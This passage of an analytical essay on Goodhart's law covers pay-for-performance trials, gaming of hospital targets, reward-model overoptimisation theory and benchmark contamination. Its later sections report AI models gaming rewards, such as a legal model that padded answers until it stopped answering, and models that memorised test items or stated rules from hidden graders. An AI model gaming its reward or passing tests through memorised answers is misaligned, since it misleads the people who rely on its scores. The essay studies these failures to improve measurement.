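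A similar trial in India had a better result. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) studied rural government primary schools in Andhra Pradesh, where teachers in randomly chosen schools earned bonuses if their pupils' mathematics and language scores improved. After two years, pupils in these schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the other schools. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, although teachers earned no bonuses for those subjects.

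Glewwe and colleagues note that an earlier version of the Indian study also found gains on questions in an unfamiliar format that tested understanding. As in Kenya, teachers held more preparation sessions but did not come to school more often. Glewwe and colleagues warned that skill at taking tests might explain part of the wider gains, because some of the questions in the other subjects were multiple-choice. They also suggested that the Indian teachers might be better trained, or that individual bonuses might encourage deeper changes than prizes for a whole school. Individual bonuses can be only part of the explanation, because scores also rose in the Indian schools that rewarded teachers as a group, though by less over the two years.

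### Rewarded and unrewarded care in Britain

In 2004 the National Health Service began paying family doctors for meeting quality targets, such as measuring the blood pressure of patients with heart disease. Up to 25% of their income depended on the scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) examined the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. It compared each of 42 activities, 23 that the scheme rewarded and 19 that it did not, with a projection of that activity's trend from before the scheme.

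In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities were above their projections, and unrewarded care as a whole was in line with its projection. By the third year, 14 rewarded activities were still above their projections, but six had fallen below. Seven of the nine unrewarded measurement activities, such as checking cholesterol, were below their projections, and the nine together fell short by 5.6 percentage points. Unrewarded prescribing was also below its projection, although the results varied widely between activities.

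Although unrewarded care was below the projection, it was still better in the third year than in the first. It had improved more slowly than before. Concluding that the payments caused this slowdown requires assuming that the earlier pace would have continued without them. Doran and colleagues found that, before the scheme, trends from the first two years predicted the third well, but they had no practices outside the scheme for comparison because it began everywhere at once.

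The most recent review, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), covers 30 studies of the scheme. For the 11 with suitable data, it compares recorded care with earlier trends, both after payments began and after they stopped. The table gives the median difference in percentage points.

| Kind of care | Payment began: 1 year | Payment began: 3 years | Payment stopped: 1 year | Payment stopped: 3 years |
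|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex tasks, such as diabetic eye screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Results, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatments and immunisations | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| All | +6.1 | +0.7 | −10.7 | −12.8 |

The losses after payments stopped look larger than the gains after they began, partly because the two halves of the table cover different activities. For 14 groups of activities that appear in both halves, the median gain after three years was 1.4 points and the median loss was 3.9. The three-year gains may also be too low, because much of this care was already improving fast before 2004. For some activities, that trend would have passed 100% of patients if it had continued. Ho and colleagues left those out, but others were probably close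 enough to 100% that their improvement would have slowed with or without the payments.

Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, followed 12 activities that family doctors stopped being paid for in 2014 and six that they were still paid for. According to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, performance fell at once on the 12 and changed little on the six. Some of the fall may have been only in the paperwork, since doctors no longer had a reason to record advice they still gave. But Bruce Guthrie, who led the study, pointed out in the University of Dundee's *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* that laboratory tests had declined too, which suggests that patients did receive less care.

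Other studies found much the same with different methods. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compares Scotland, which dropped the whole scheme in 2016, with England, which kept it. Its results are among those in the right half of the table. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (Matias, Jacobs and Aragón, 2024) covers checks for people with serious mental illness. The number of weight, cholesterol and alcohol checks changed immediately when the payments ended, and again when they returned.

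*Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014), however, found that performance generally stayed stable after payments ended. Other parts of the scheme still rewarded the same activities, which Ho and colleagues offer as a likely reason for such a result. For example, a doctor no longer paid for measuring blood pressure still has to measure it to be paid for controlling it.

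The evidence on patients' health is mixed. For the conditions in the scheme, emergency admissions that good family care can prevent had fallen by about 8% relative to other admissions by the third year. But other health policies had similar aims, and deaths did not fall faster than in comparable countries. The blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year, and tended to be right at the target. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared the payments for 28 activities with the lives and healthy years those activities could be expected to save, and found no relation.

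### Disagreement over waiting-time targets

In the early 2000s the British government set English hospitals strict targets for waiting times, including a four-hour limit in emergency departments for nearly all patients. It published hospital ratings, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. Reported waits fell sharply.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, accepted that much of the improvement was probably real but collected evidence of gaming. Some patients waited in ambulances outside the emergency department, because the four-hour wait was counted only from when they went in. Some ambulance services altered the recorded times of calls that had narrowly missed an eight-minute target. In the worst case, an eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling or delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A doctor there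 estimated that at least 25 people lost their sight over two years as a result.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, tested whether English hospitals moved effort away from other work, or gamed the measure, to meet the emergency waiting-time target between 2003 and 2006. They found that waiting times improved dramatically, with no evidence of any of the harmful effects critics had predicted.

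The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Bevan and Hood covered several targets, and the Bristol case concerned outpatient appointments, not emergencies. They also relied largely on incidents uncovered by inspectors and official inquiries, which show that gaming happened but not how common it was. Kelman and Friedman estimated average effects, which can hide serious harm at a few hospitals. Under the emergency target, patients probably did wait less, and any damage was probably too small or too rare to appear in the national figures.

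### Quantity and quality in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment that closely resembles the example of the builder who neglects care when he earns a bonus for speed. The researchers offered 126 workers in Chinese factories a bonus for producing more, and also recorded the quality of their work, which earned no bonus. Among workers who normally earned a flat wage, output rose a lot and quality dropped sharply. Among those already paid per item, output rose only a little and quality did not change.

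The difference between the two groups fits the theory. Workers on a flat wage had little reason to favour speed over care, so a bonus for speed changed their priorities. Workers paid by the item had already shifted towards speed, so the bonus could not move them much further. Researchers who studied only the second group would have concluded that paying for quantity is harmless, because any harm had happened before the experiment began.

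### What separates the cases

The schemes differ in many ways at once, so nobody can isolate the effect of each feature, but some comparisons between them are informative.

Spillover was largest where the paid skill also helped with the unpaid one. A child who reads better can follow a science lesson better, which may be why science improved in India and did not decline in Chicago. In British practices, by contrast, measuring one patient's blood pressure does not help get another patient's cholesterol checked. Better care did spread to patients whom the payments did not cover when the same routine served both groups. Ho and colleagues describe studies in which practices also gave these patients more advice on smoking and recorded more of their risk factors.

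Coaching was easiest where the measure was a small sample of a large subject. A mathematics exam contains a few dozen questions, and experienced teachers know which kinds come up. The four-hour target, by contrast, covered nearly every emergency patient, and patients want short waits for their own sake. A hospital that did not become faster could meet the target only by falsifying its records or making patients wait somewhere else.

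That kind of cheating is easier to catch than coaching because it leaves evidence. In the first year in Kenya, teachers at one prize school colluded with exam monitors to help pupils cheat, and the charity disqualified the school. Coaching breaks no rule and shows up only when pupils take a different test. For similar reasons, Klein and colleagues recommended that states check their results with occasional outside tests, and Ho and colleagues recommended measuring care independently instead of using the figures that practices report to get paid.

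These studies do not show that damage grows steadily with the size of the reward. The average Indian bonus was about 3% of a year's pay, or roughly a third of a month's, in the same range as the Kenyan prizes. British doctors had far more at stake, yet the work that earned them no reward fell only slightly behind its earlier trend. Larger rewards probably increase the temptation to cheat, but the type of work and the quality of the measure seem to affect the damage at least as much as the size of the reward does.

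### What carries over to trained models

Like schools, AI developers respond to incentives and can choose what to count. They can, for example, report only the benchmarks on which their model did well, much as Chicago's schools moved weak pupils into special education.

The lesson about test formats is the most likely to apply to models. The Chicago and Kenyan pupils picked up skills that suited one kind of question, and a model that trains on thousands of similar tasks has many more chances to do so. The lesson about spillover also applies, at least in principle. Whether training on one task helps with another depends on what the two have in common, as it did for reading and science.

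Some of the Kenyan teachers learned only at the first prize ceremony that absent pupils lowered their scores, and changed their behaviour once they understood the rules. A model can find shortcuts without understanding the scoring, because reinforcement learning strengthens any attempt that happens to exploit a gap in the grader. The number of attempts therefore matters more for a model than for a teacher, who gets one set of exam results a year.

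Drilling students tires teachers, and a British medical practice has only so many appointments in a day, but a model does not get tired. If its code becomes less readable during training, the cause must be something the training changed.

Ho and colleagues suggest that payments may have weakened doctors' own motivation to maintain quality, which would help explain why care got worse when the payments stopped. This explanation doesn't carry over simply to a model either, since a model has no salary to lose and no colleagues whose respect it needs. Training for a score may weaken a model's careful habits, but the remedy would be different training, whereas for doctors it might be better working conditions or more trust.

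People and models also respond differently when a reward ends. The Kenyan gains vanished within a year, and British doctors cut back on some checks as soon as the payments stopped, because people keep adjusting to current incentives. A model keeps what it has learned until further training changes its weights, so removing a bad reward stops the damage from growing but does not undo it. Unlike schools and hospitals, however, developers can go back to a copy of the model saved before the training.

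Saved copies also make the effects easier to study. Doran and colleagues had to estimate how British care would have developed without the payments. An AI developer can train one copy of a saved model with the reward and another without it, then give both the same tests of what the reward didn't measure.

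## How strong selection picks out errors in the measure

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest benchmark score. Even if nobody trains on test items or looks for gaps in the grader, that score will overstate how good the model is, because the highest score usually reflects luck as well as ability.

Suppose each version's quality is a random draw from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Its measurement error is a second, independent draw from the same distribution, and its score is the sum of the two. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.5. Because quality and error vary equally, half of this apparent gain is error on average, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.8.

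*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal distributions, which is that the real share of the gain equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the standard deviation of error is half that of quality, 80% of the gain is real. Suppose a 500-task test has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the true abilities of 100 versions also have a standard deviation of about 2 points. The version with the best score will look 7 points better than the average version but will be only about 3.5 points better.

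Selection has still helped, since a version picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. Choosing from 10,000 versions instead of 100 would raise the expected score to 5.4 and the expected quality to 2.7. With errors like these, stronger selection makes the score overstate quality by more, but it never lowers the expected quality.

### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and argue that no inexact measure can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone and calls this the easiest variant to beat, because statistics can correct for it. Both claims are right. A developer who knows how large the errors are can halve the top score and get an estimate that isn't inflated. But halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the developer still picks the same version. The correction changes the choice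 only if some scores are noisier than others, for instance because some versions took a shorter test.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes scores into a range where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Among models that solve 20% to 60% of a programming benchmark, a higher score may reliably indicate a better programmer. Near 100%, most of the remaining tasks may have faulty tests, which a model can pass only by guessing what the tests require.

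Causal Goodhart occurs only when someone intervenes. For example, good models tend to both fix bugs and submit patches in exactly the format that the grading program accepts. If a developer trains a model on the format alone, its score rises but it gets no better at fixing bugs.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. A company may choose a coding model by its benchmark score, and suppliers who want the contract then tune their models to that benchmark. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones.

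### Why large errors matter most

Whether quality keeps rising under stronger selection depends largely on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In this example, half the versions are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. The score is again quality plus error, and the developer keeps only versions that score above a cutoff. The table gives the percentage of kept versions that are good for three kinds of error: normal with standard deviation 1, exponential with mean 1, and a power law in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1.

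| Cutoff score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

To reach the cutoff, a bad version needs an error one point larger than a good version does. With normal errors, that extra point becomes harder to get by chance as the cutoff rises. With exponential errors, it reduces the chance by the same factor at every cutoff, so the quality of the selected versions levels off. Under the power law, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a good version is hardly more likely than a bad one to reach a high cutoff.

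El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved the flat and falling patterns for qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also suggest a rule of thumb for how selective it is safe to be. If measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% can be counterproductive, and safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are for heavy-tailed errors, and they don't hold for all such errors. In another of their examples, where both quality and error follow power laws, the harm begins only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million.

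Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved more general results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of quality and have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, stronger selection raises expected quality without limit. If the errors have heavy tails, sufficiently heavier than those of quality, expected quality returns to what it was with no selection.

They also examined a common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty gives no guarantee when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can earn an enormous average reward by very rarely producing a vastly overrated answer, which barely changes its probabilities.

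Whether errors are independent of quality matters as much as how heavy their tails are. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the scores of very good and very bad candidates are exact, while those of middling candidates have normal errors that average zero. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling candidates with large positive errors, and expected quality falls to average. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that if quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, quality keeps rising with stronger selection even when the two are correlated. But in a case where errors were heavy-tailed and tended to be largest for the worst candidates, stronger selection reduced quality to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which quality falls without limit.

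There is some evidence about real tails, mostly from reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found that their scores mostly looked normally distributed, although one gave ambiguous results on random text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) also treats the upper tail of reward-model scores as normal, after looking at 5,000 samples for each of several partial answers. But light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them, and they don't show whether independence holds.

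### The rise and fall in language models

The best-known measurements are from a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

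They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. The gold score followed a different curve for each:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model. The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it erodes, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues warned that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

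The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data generally led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising indefinitely, so Gao and colleagues attributed its fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspected that large errors went with low quality, although OpenAI's reward models might also have had heavier tails than the models Kwa's group tested. Gao's experiment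 could not detect any difference between the gold model's judgments and those of real people.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Under this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Permitting more divergence than the data supports adds no gain and risks overoptimisation. They also note that Rafailov and others found the same rise and fall in 2024 with methods that train on preferences directly, without a reward model.

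A proxy's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how much optimisation it can withstand. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges of creative writing to choose between two stories. Some judges reasoned before choosing, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But when the judges' choices were used to train a writing model, the judges that answered at once produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. With one reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a writer reached with an untrained judge of the same kind. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A follow-up with another gold model was inconclusive.

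### Running into a wall

Performance on the real goal can also rise and then fall without luck or a learned reward model. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated worlds small enough to calculate everything exactly. They described an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions less. Total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of possible behaviours. That space has flat boundaries because an agent that does more of one thing has to do less of another.

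A simple example has two quantities, useful content x and padding y. The proxy is x + y and the true reward is x − y/2. Both quantities start at 0, and x cannot exceed 1 or y exceed 3. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase both equally until x reaches its limit, when the proxy is 2 and the true reward is ½. After that only padding can grow, so the true reward starts to fall, even though the proxy is no more flawed than before. When y reaches its limit, the proxy is 4 and the true reward is −½.

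The angle between the two directions is about 72° here. As long as it is below 90°, optimising the proxy helps at first. More optimisation makes a later fall more likely because the path meets more walls, and a smaller angle makes it less likely.

In experiments with 30,400 data points, Karwowski and colleagues saw the true reward rise and then drop 19.3% of the time as they optimized a proxy for it more strongly. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a random one, so the percentage depends on how they blended the two and isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real training.

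Their remedy is to stop early. The developer supplies θ, the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. Beyond that point, at least one reward within angle θ of the proxy would get worse. In the example with θ = 72°, the threshold is about 1.34. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit before the wall and 1 after it, so training stops at the wall, which is the right place.

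But the rule has to allow for the worst case, so it can stop training too early. If padding were useful and the true reward were x + y/2, training would stop at the same wall with a reward of 1.5, when continuing would have raised it to 2.5. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule also depends on a sound estimate of θ. If the true angle is larger than the estimate, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

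### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and total words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

Nearly all of this fall came from missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90% to 10.9%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). But the reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Responses grew until they hit the limit, which probably cut off many of the answers. The model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and Sahoo and Shenk could not separate the two explanations without a longer limit.

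When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before training, but this is based on only about 35 answers. In a smaller test set, it got one of five right. The study also had only one training run, so it is weak evidence about whether the model's legal reasoning changed.

Accuracy on the smaller test set declined early, from 50% to 44% to 33% at three checkpoints in the first tenth of training, while the reward rose. The initial improvement seen in Gao and colleagues' curves did not appear here, which is unsurprising because the reward had almost no correlation with correctness. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and others on picking the best of several answers, in which quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover. The paper also notes that a proxy with the same error everywhere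 does no harm, because it still ranks all answers correctly.

### Exact answer checks

Most of this theory concerns learned reward models, whose errors vary smoothly from answer to answer. Many benchmarks instead use an exact check, such as a unit test or a comparison with the correct number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that such checks have a different weakness, because a lucky guess or a fabricated argument can score as high as sound reasoning.

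Selection works differently when the check is pass/fail. Suppose 20% of a model's patches are correct and pass the tests, 5% are wrong but also pass, and the rest fail. If a developer generates many patches and keeps one that passes, it will be correct 80% of the time. Generating more patches makes it likelier that at least one passes, but the 80% stays the same because the tests cannot rank the passing patches. On a harder task, where 0.1% of patches are correct and 1% are wrong but pass, a passing patch is correct only about 9% of the time. Reinforcement learning can also change these proportions, because it makes both kinds of passing patch more likely, and the wrong kind may be easier to produce.

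Chance errors in a whole benchmark score are fairly harmless by comparison. The score averages many tasks, so these errors are close to normally distributed, and they cannot exceed 100 percentage points. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. But memorised test items also raise a score, and they are not chance errors. When a developer reuses one test many times, chance errors can also build up in the developer's choices. The formulas for reward models predict neither effect.

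## Learning the test's own items and format

A fixed benchmark has the same questions, answers and format every time, so a model can learn the test itself as well as the subject. This exposure can range from practising similar tasks, to learning what the grader rewards, to memorising whole questions with their answers. More exposure makes a score less trustworthy, but exposure alone does not show how inflated the score is, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised.

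### Practice on the test task

A model that has practised a benchmark's kind of question has an advantage even if it has never seen a test item. It may have learned to work through a problem before choosing an option, or to put the final answer in the expected place. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call such practice "training on the test task". It isn't cheating, but it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it. They propose giving every model the same relevant practice before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that this removed apparent gaps between newer and older models and made rankings more consistent across benchmarks.

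The remedy needs suitable training material, which many benchmarks lack. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, comes with training questions that are mostly about reading comprehension. One model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on which collection of worked solutions it was trained on.

Wang and Heckel therefore replaced the worked solutions with reinforcement learning in two steps. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers each of the benchmark's other questions several times, without access to the correct answers, and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. This can work because a model's most common answer is often better than a typical single attempt. Changing the first practice question moved accuracy on MATH500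 by less than one point. To check for overfitting to the test's questions, they also trained models on one half of MATH500 and tested them on the other. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

They then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the further-trained versions led by an average of 27 points. After every model received the same practice, the gap almost disappeared, and the original model beat several of the others. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept its lead.

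Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning were really gains in familiarity. Some of the 27 points may instead reflect differences in how the tests were run, since the published scores came from different teams. The practice is also reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, much like the training behind several of the other versions. The result therefore shows that the original model could pick up most of the gains quickly, but it doesn't show that the gains were never real. Someone who uses a model without training it further is still better off with the version that has already practised.

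Lack of practice can also hide ability. On one benchmark, models diagnose clinical cases from the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans. Untuned models did poorly, but after the same two-step practice they were about as accurate as human doctors.

### Small changes to familiar tasks

One way to check whether a model has learned particular tasks is to change them slightly. Geeky Gadgets' *DeepSWE AI Coding Model Benchmark Finally Solves AI Training Data Contamination* describes DeepSWE, a programming benchmark whose makers wrote new tasks for 91 open-source projects so that no model would have seen them in training. In October 2026, Lo and Lo released MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of DeepSWE tasks and adjusts the tests to match. A typical change requires lowercase filenames.

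*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports how two Chinese models performed on 89 tasks that exist in both original and altered versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%, respectively.

Both models scored lower on DeepSWE when its tasks included an extra requirement. They may have overfitted to the familiar tasks, as benchmaxxing would produce, but an extra requirement can make a task harder for anyone. Only a comparison with human programmers, or with a model that had certainly never practised on DeepSWE, could show how much of the fall comes from familiarity. Both models kept about four-fifths of their scores, so most of what they could do on DeepSWE did not depend on the original version of each task.

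Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, saw a change in the same direction when it moved 60% of its index to tests with private questions or hidden answers. The leading model's advantage over the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. However, the company changed several of the tests at the same time, and it counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight although that model's weights were not yet available.

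### Rules that only the grader knew

Terminal-Bench gives an agent practical command-line tasks, then checks the results with tests the agent cannot see. In November 2026, Schaeffer and Räuker reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from these hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the hidden rule.

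Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, using an AI judge to check whether the models stated rules that appeared neither in the instructions nor in anything they had read during the task. K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 on 1. In another version, the researchers wrote the opening of each model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro then included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 on 6.

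One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions set no limits on how high or low each voice could go, but K3.1 Pro listed the four ranges that the hidden tests check. In a task about measuring radioactivity in food, it considered an extra correction that seemed physically right. It left the correction out because it mistakenly believed its instructions forbade it, and the hidden test accepted its answer.

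K3.1 Pro probably matched so many rules because it had seen the tests, or something derived from them, in training. Some matches may be guesses, since vocal ranges follow conventions that any musician knows, and a model asked to list instructions may invent a few. But K3 could have guessed in the same ways, and it matched far fewer rules. Training on the tests is a more serious problem than practice on similar tasks, because the model can satisfy the grader without working out what the job requires.

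### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench also relies on tests that the model cannot see, so each bug report has to include everything the tests require. Many of the original reports didn't. OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 of the original tasks, and in August 2024 it released the 500 best as SWE-benchVerified. A patch still has to pass every test.

AI companies soon quoted their SWE-bench Verified scores at nearly every major release. But progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark.

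OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 coding tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one task's tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the bug report, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the bug report did not describe. One such report described a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a code change that had repaired three errors. The remaining flawed tasks had other problems.

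The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, which OpenAI chose deliberately and among which flawed tasks would be more common. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

When a test checks for something the task doesn't state, a model that passes has either guessed well or been trained on the answer. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new option called `edit_only` in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The bug report did not explicitly ask for this option, but GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that it had been added around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public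 release notes without seeing the benchmark, but the effect on its score would be the same, because the notes describe the change it was supposed to work out.

OpenAI then looked for leaks more systematically. For every task, it had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns and try to get them to reveal details they should not know. GPT-5 had the real fix in front of it, so a second model checked that it had not given too much away. All three knew some of the tasks:

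- GPT-5.2, given a fragment of a bug report about logging in without a username, produced the exact fix. The fix also covered a missing password, which the report's title did not mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the function that a fix had changed, and quoted the programmer's comment above the changed lines word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the bug report and the fix, including the line numbers.

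In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same, recommending a successor, SWE-bench Pro, for now. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls this the most visible case of a problem researchers had been pointing out for years.

OpenAI claimed more than its evidence showed when it announced that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in software development, and increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The audit does show that a difference of a few points near 80% means little. The published examples also prove that models remembered certain tasks, but they don't show what share of the solved tasks the models remembered, or how many of those they would otherwise have failed. The examples therefore give no reason to think that the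 earlier rise in scores, from a few per cent to more than 70%, came mostly from memory.

### Whole test sets in base models

A base model is a language model that has been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to follow instructions. To test a base model, researchers usually show it a few solved questions and then a new question to answer. If they let it keep generating text after its answer, it will often write more questions in the same style. Qin and colleagues did this with four public base models on 20 benchmarks and checked whether the extra questions were real test items.

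Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval, then wrote out the next four in order with the official solutions. It also copied a typo, "examble". Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, all its options and the correct answer. By this standard, 96% of HumanEval had leaked into ERNIE, compared with 74% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 7% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base.

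They then recalculated every score with the leaked items marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo's average fell by 5.0 points, and the other two fell by less than 1.5 points each.

This correction overstates the loss because it assumes the model would have failed every leaked item without having seen it. The paper's figures for ERNIE show how much this matters. In the table, the score on the remaining items is the corrected score divided by the share of items that had not leaked.

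| Benchmark | Items leaked | Reported score | Score with leaked items marked wrong | Score on remaining items only | Reported scores of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 | 72–85 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97 | 88–96 |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 34.6% | 59.2 | 32.8 | about 50 | 48–51 |

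With 80.1% of GSM8K marked wrong, even a perfect model could score no more than 19.9, so ERNIE's 17.2 is a poor measure of its arithmetic ability. ERNIE scored 74.6 on MATH-500, the best of the four, although that test is much harder and the researchers found no leaked items in it. It could presumably have solved most of the GSM8K problems unaided.

On GPQA, by contrast, the leak probably does explain ERNIE's lead. ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked questions right and 50% of the others. The other models scored roughly 50% on the whole test.

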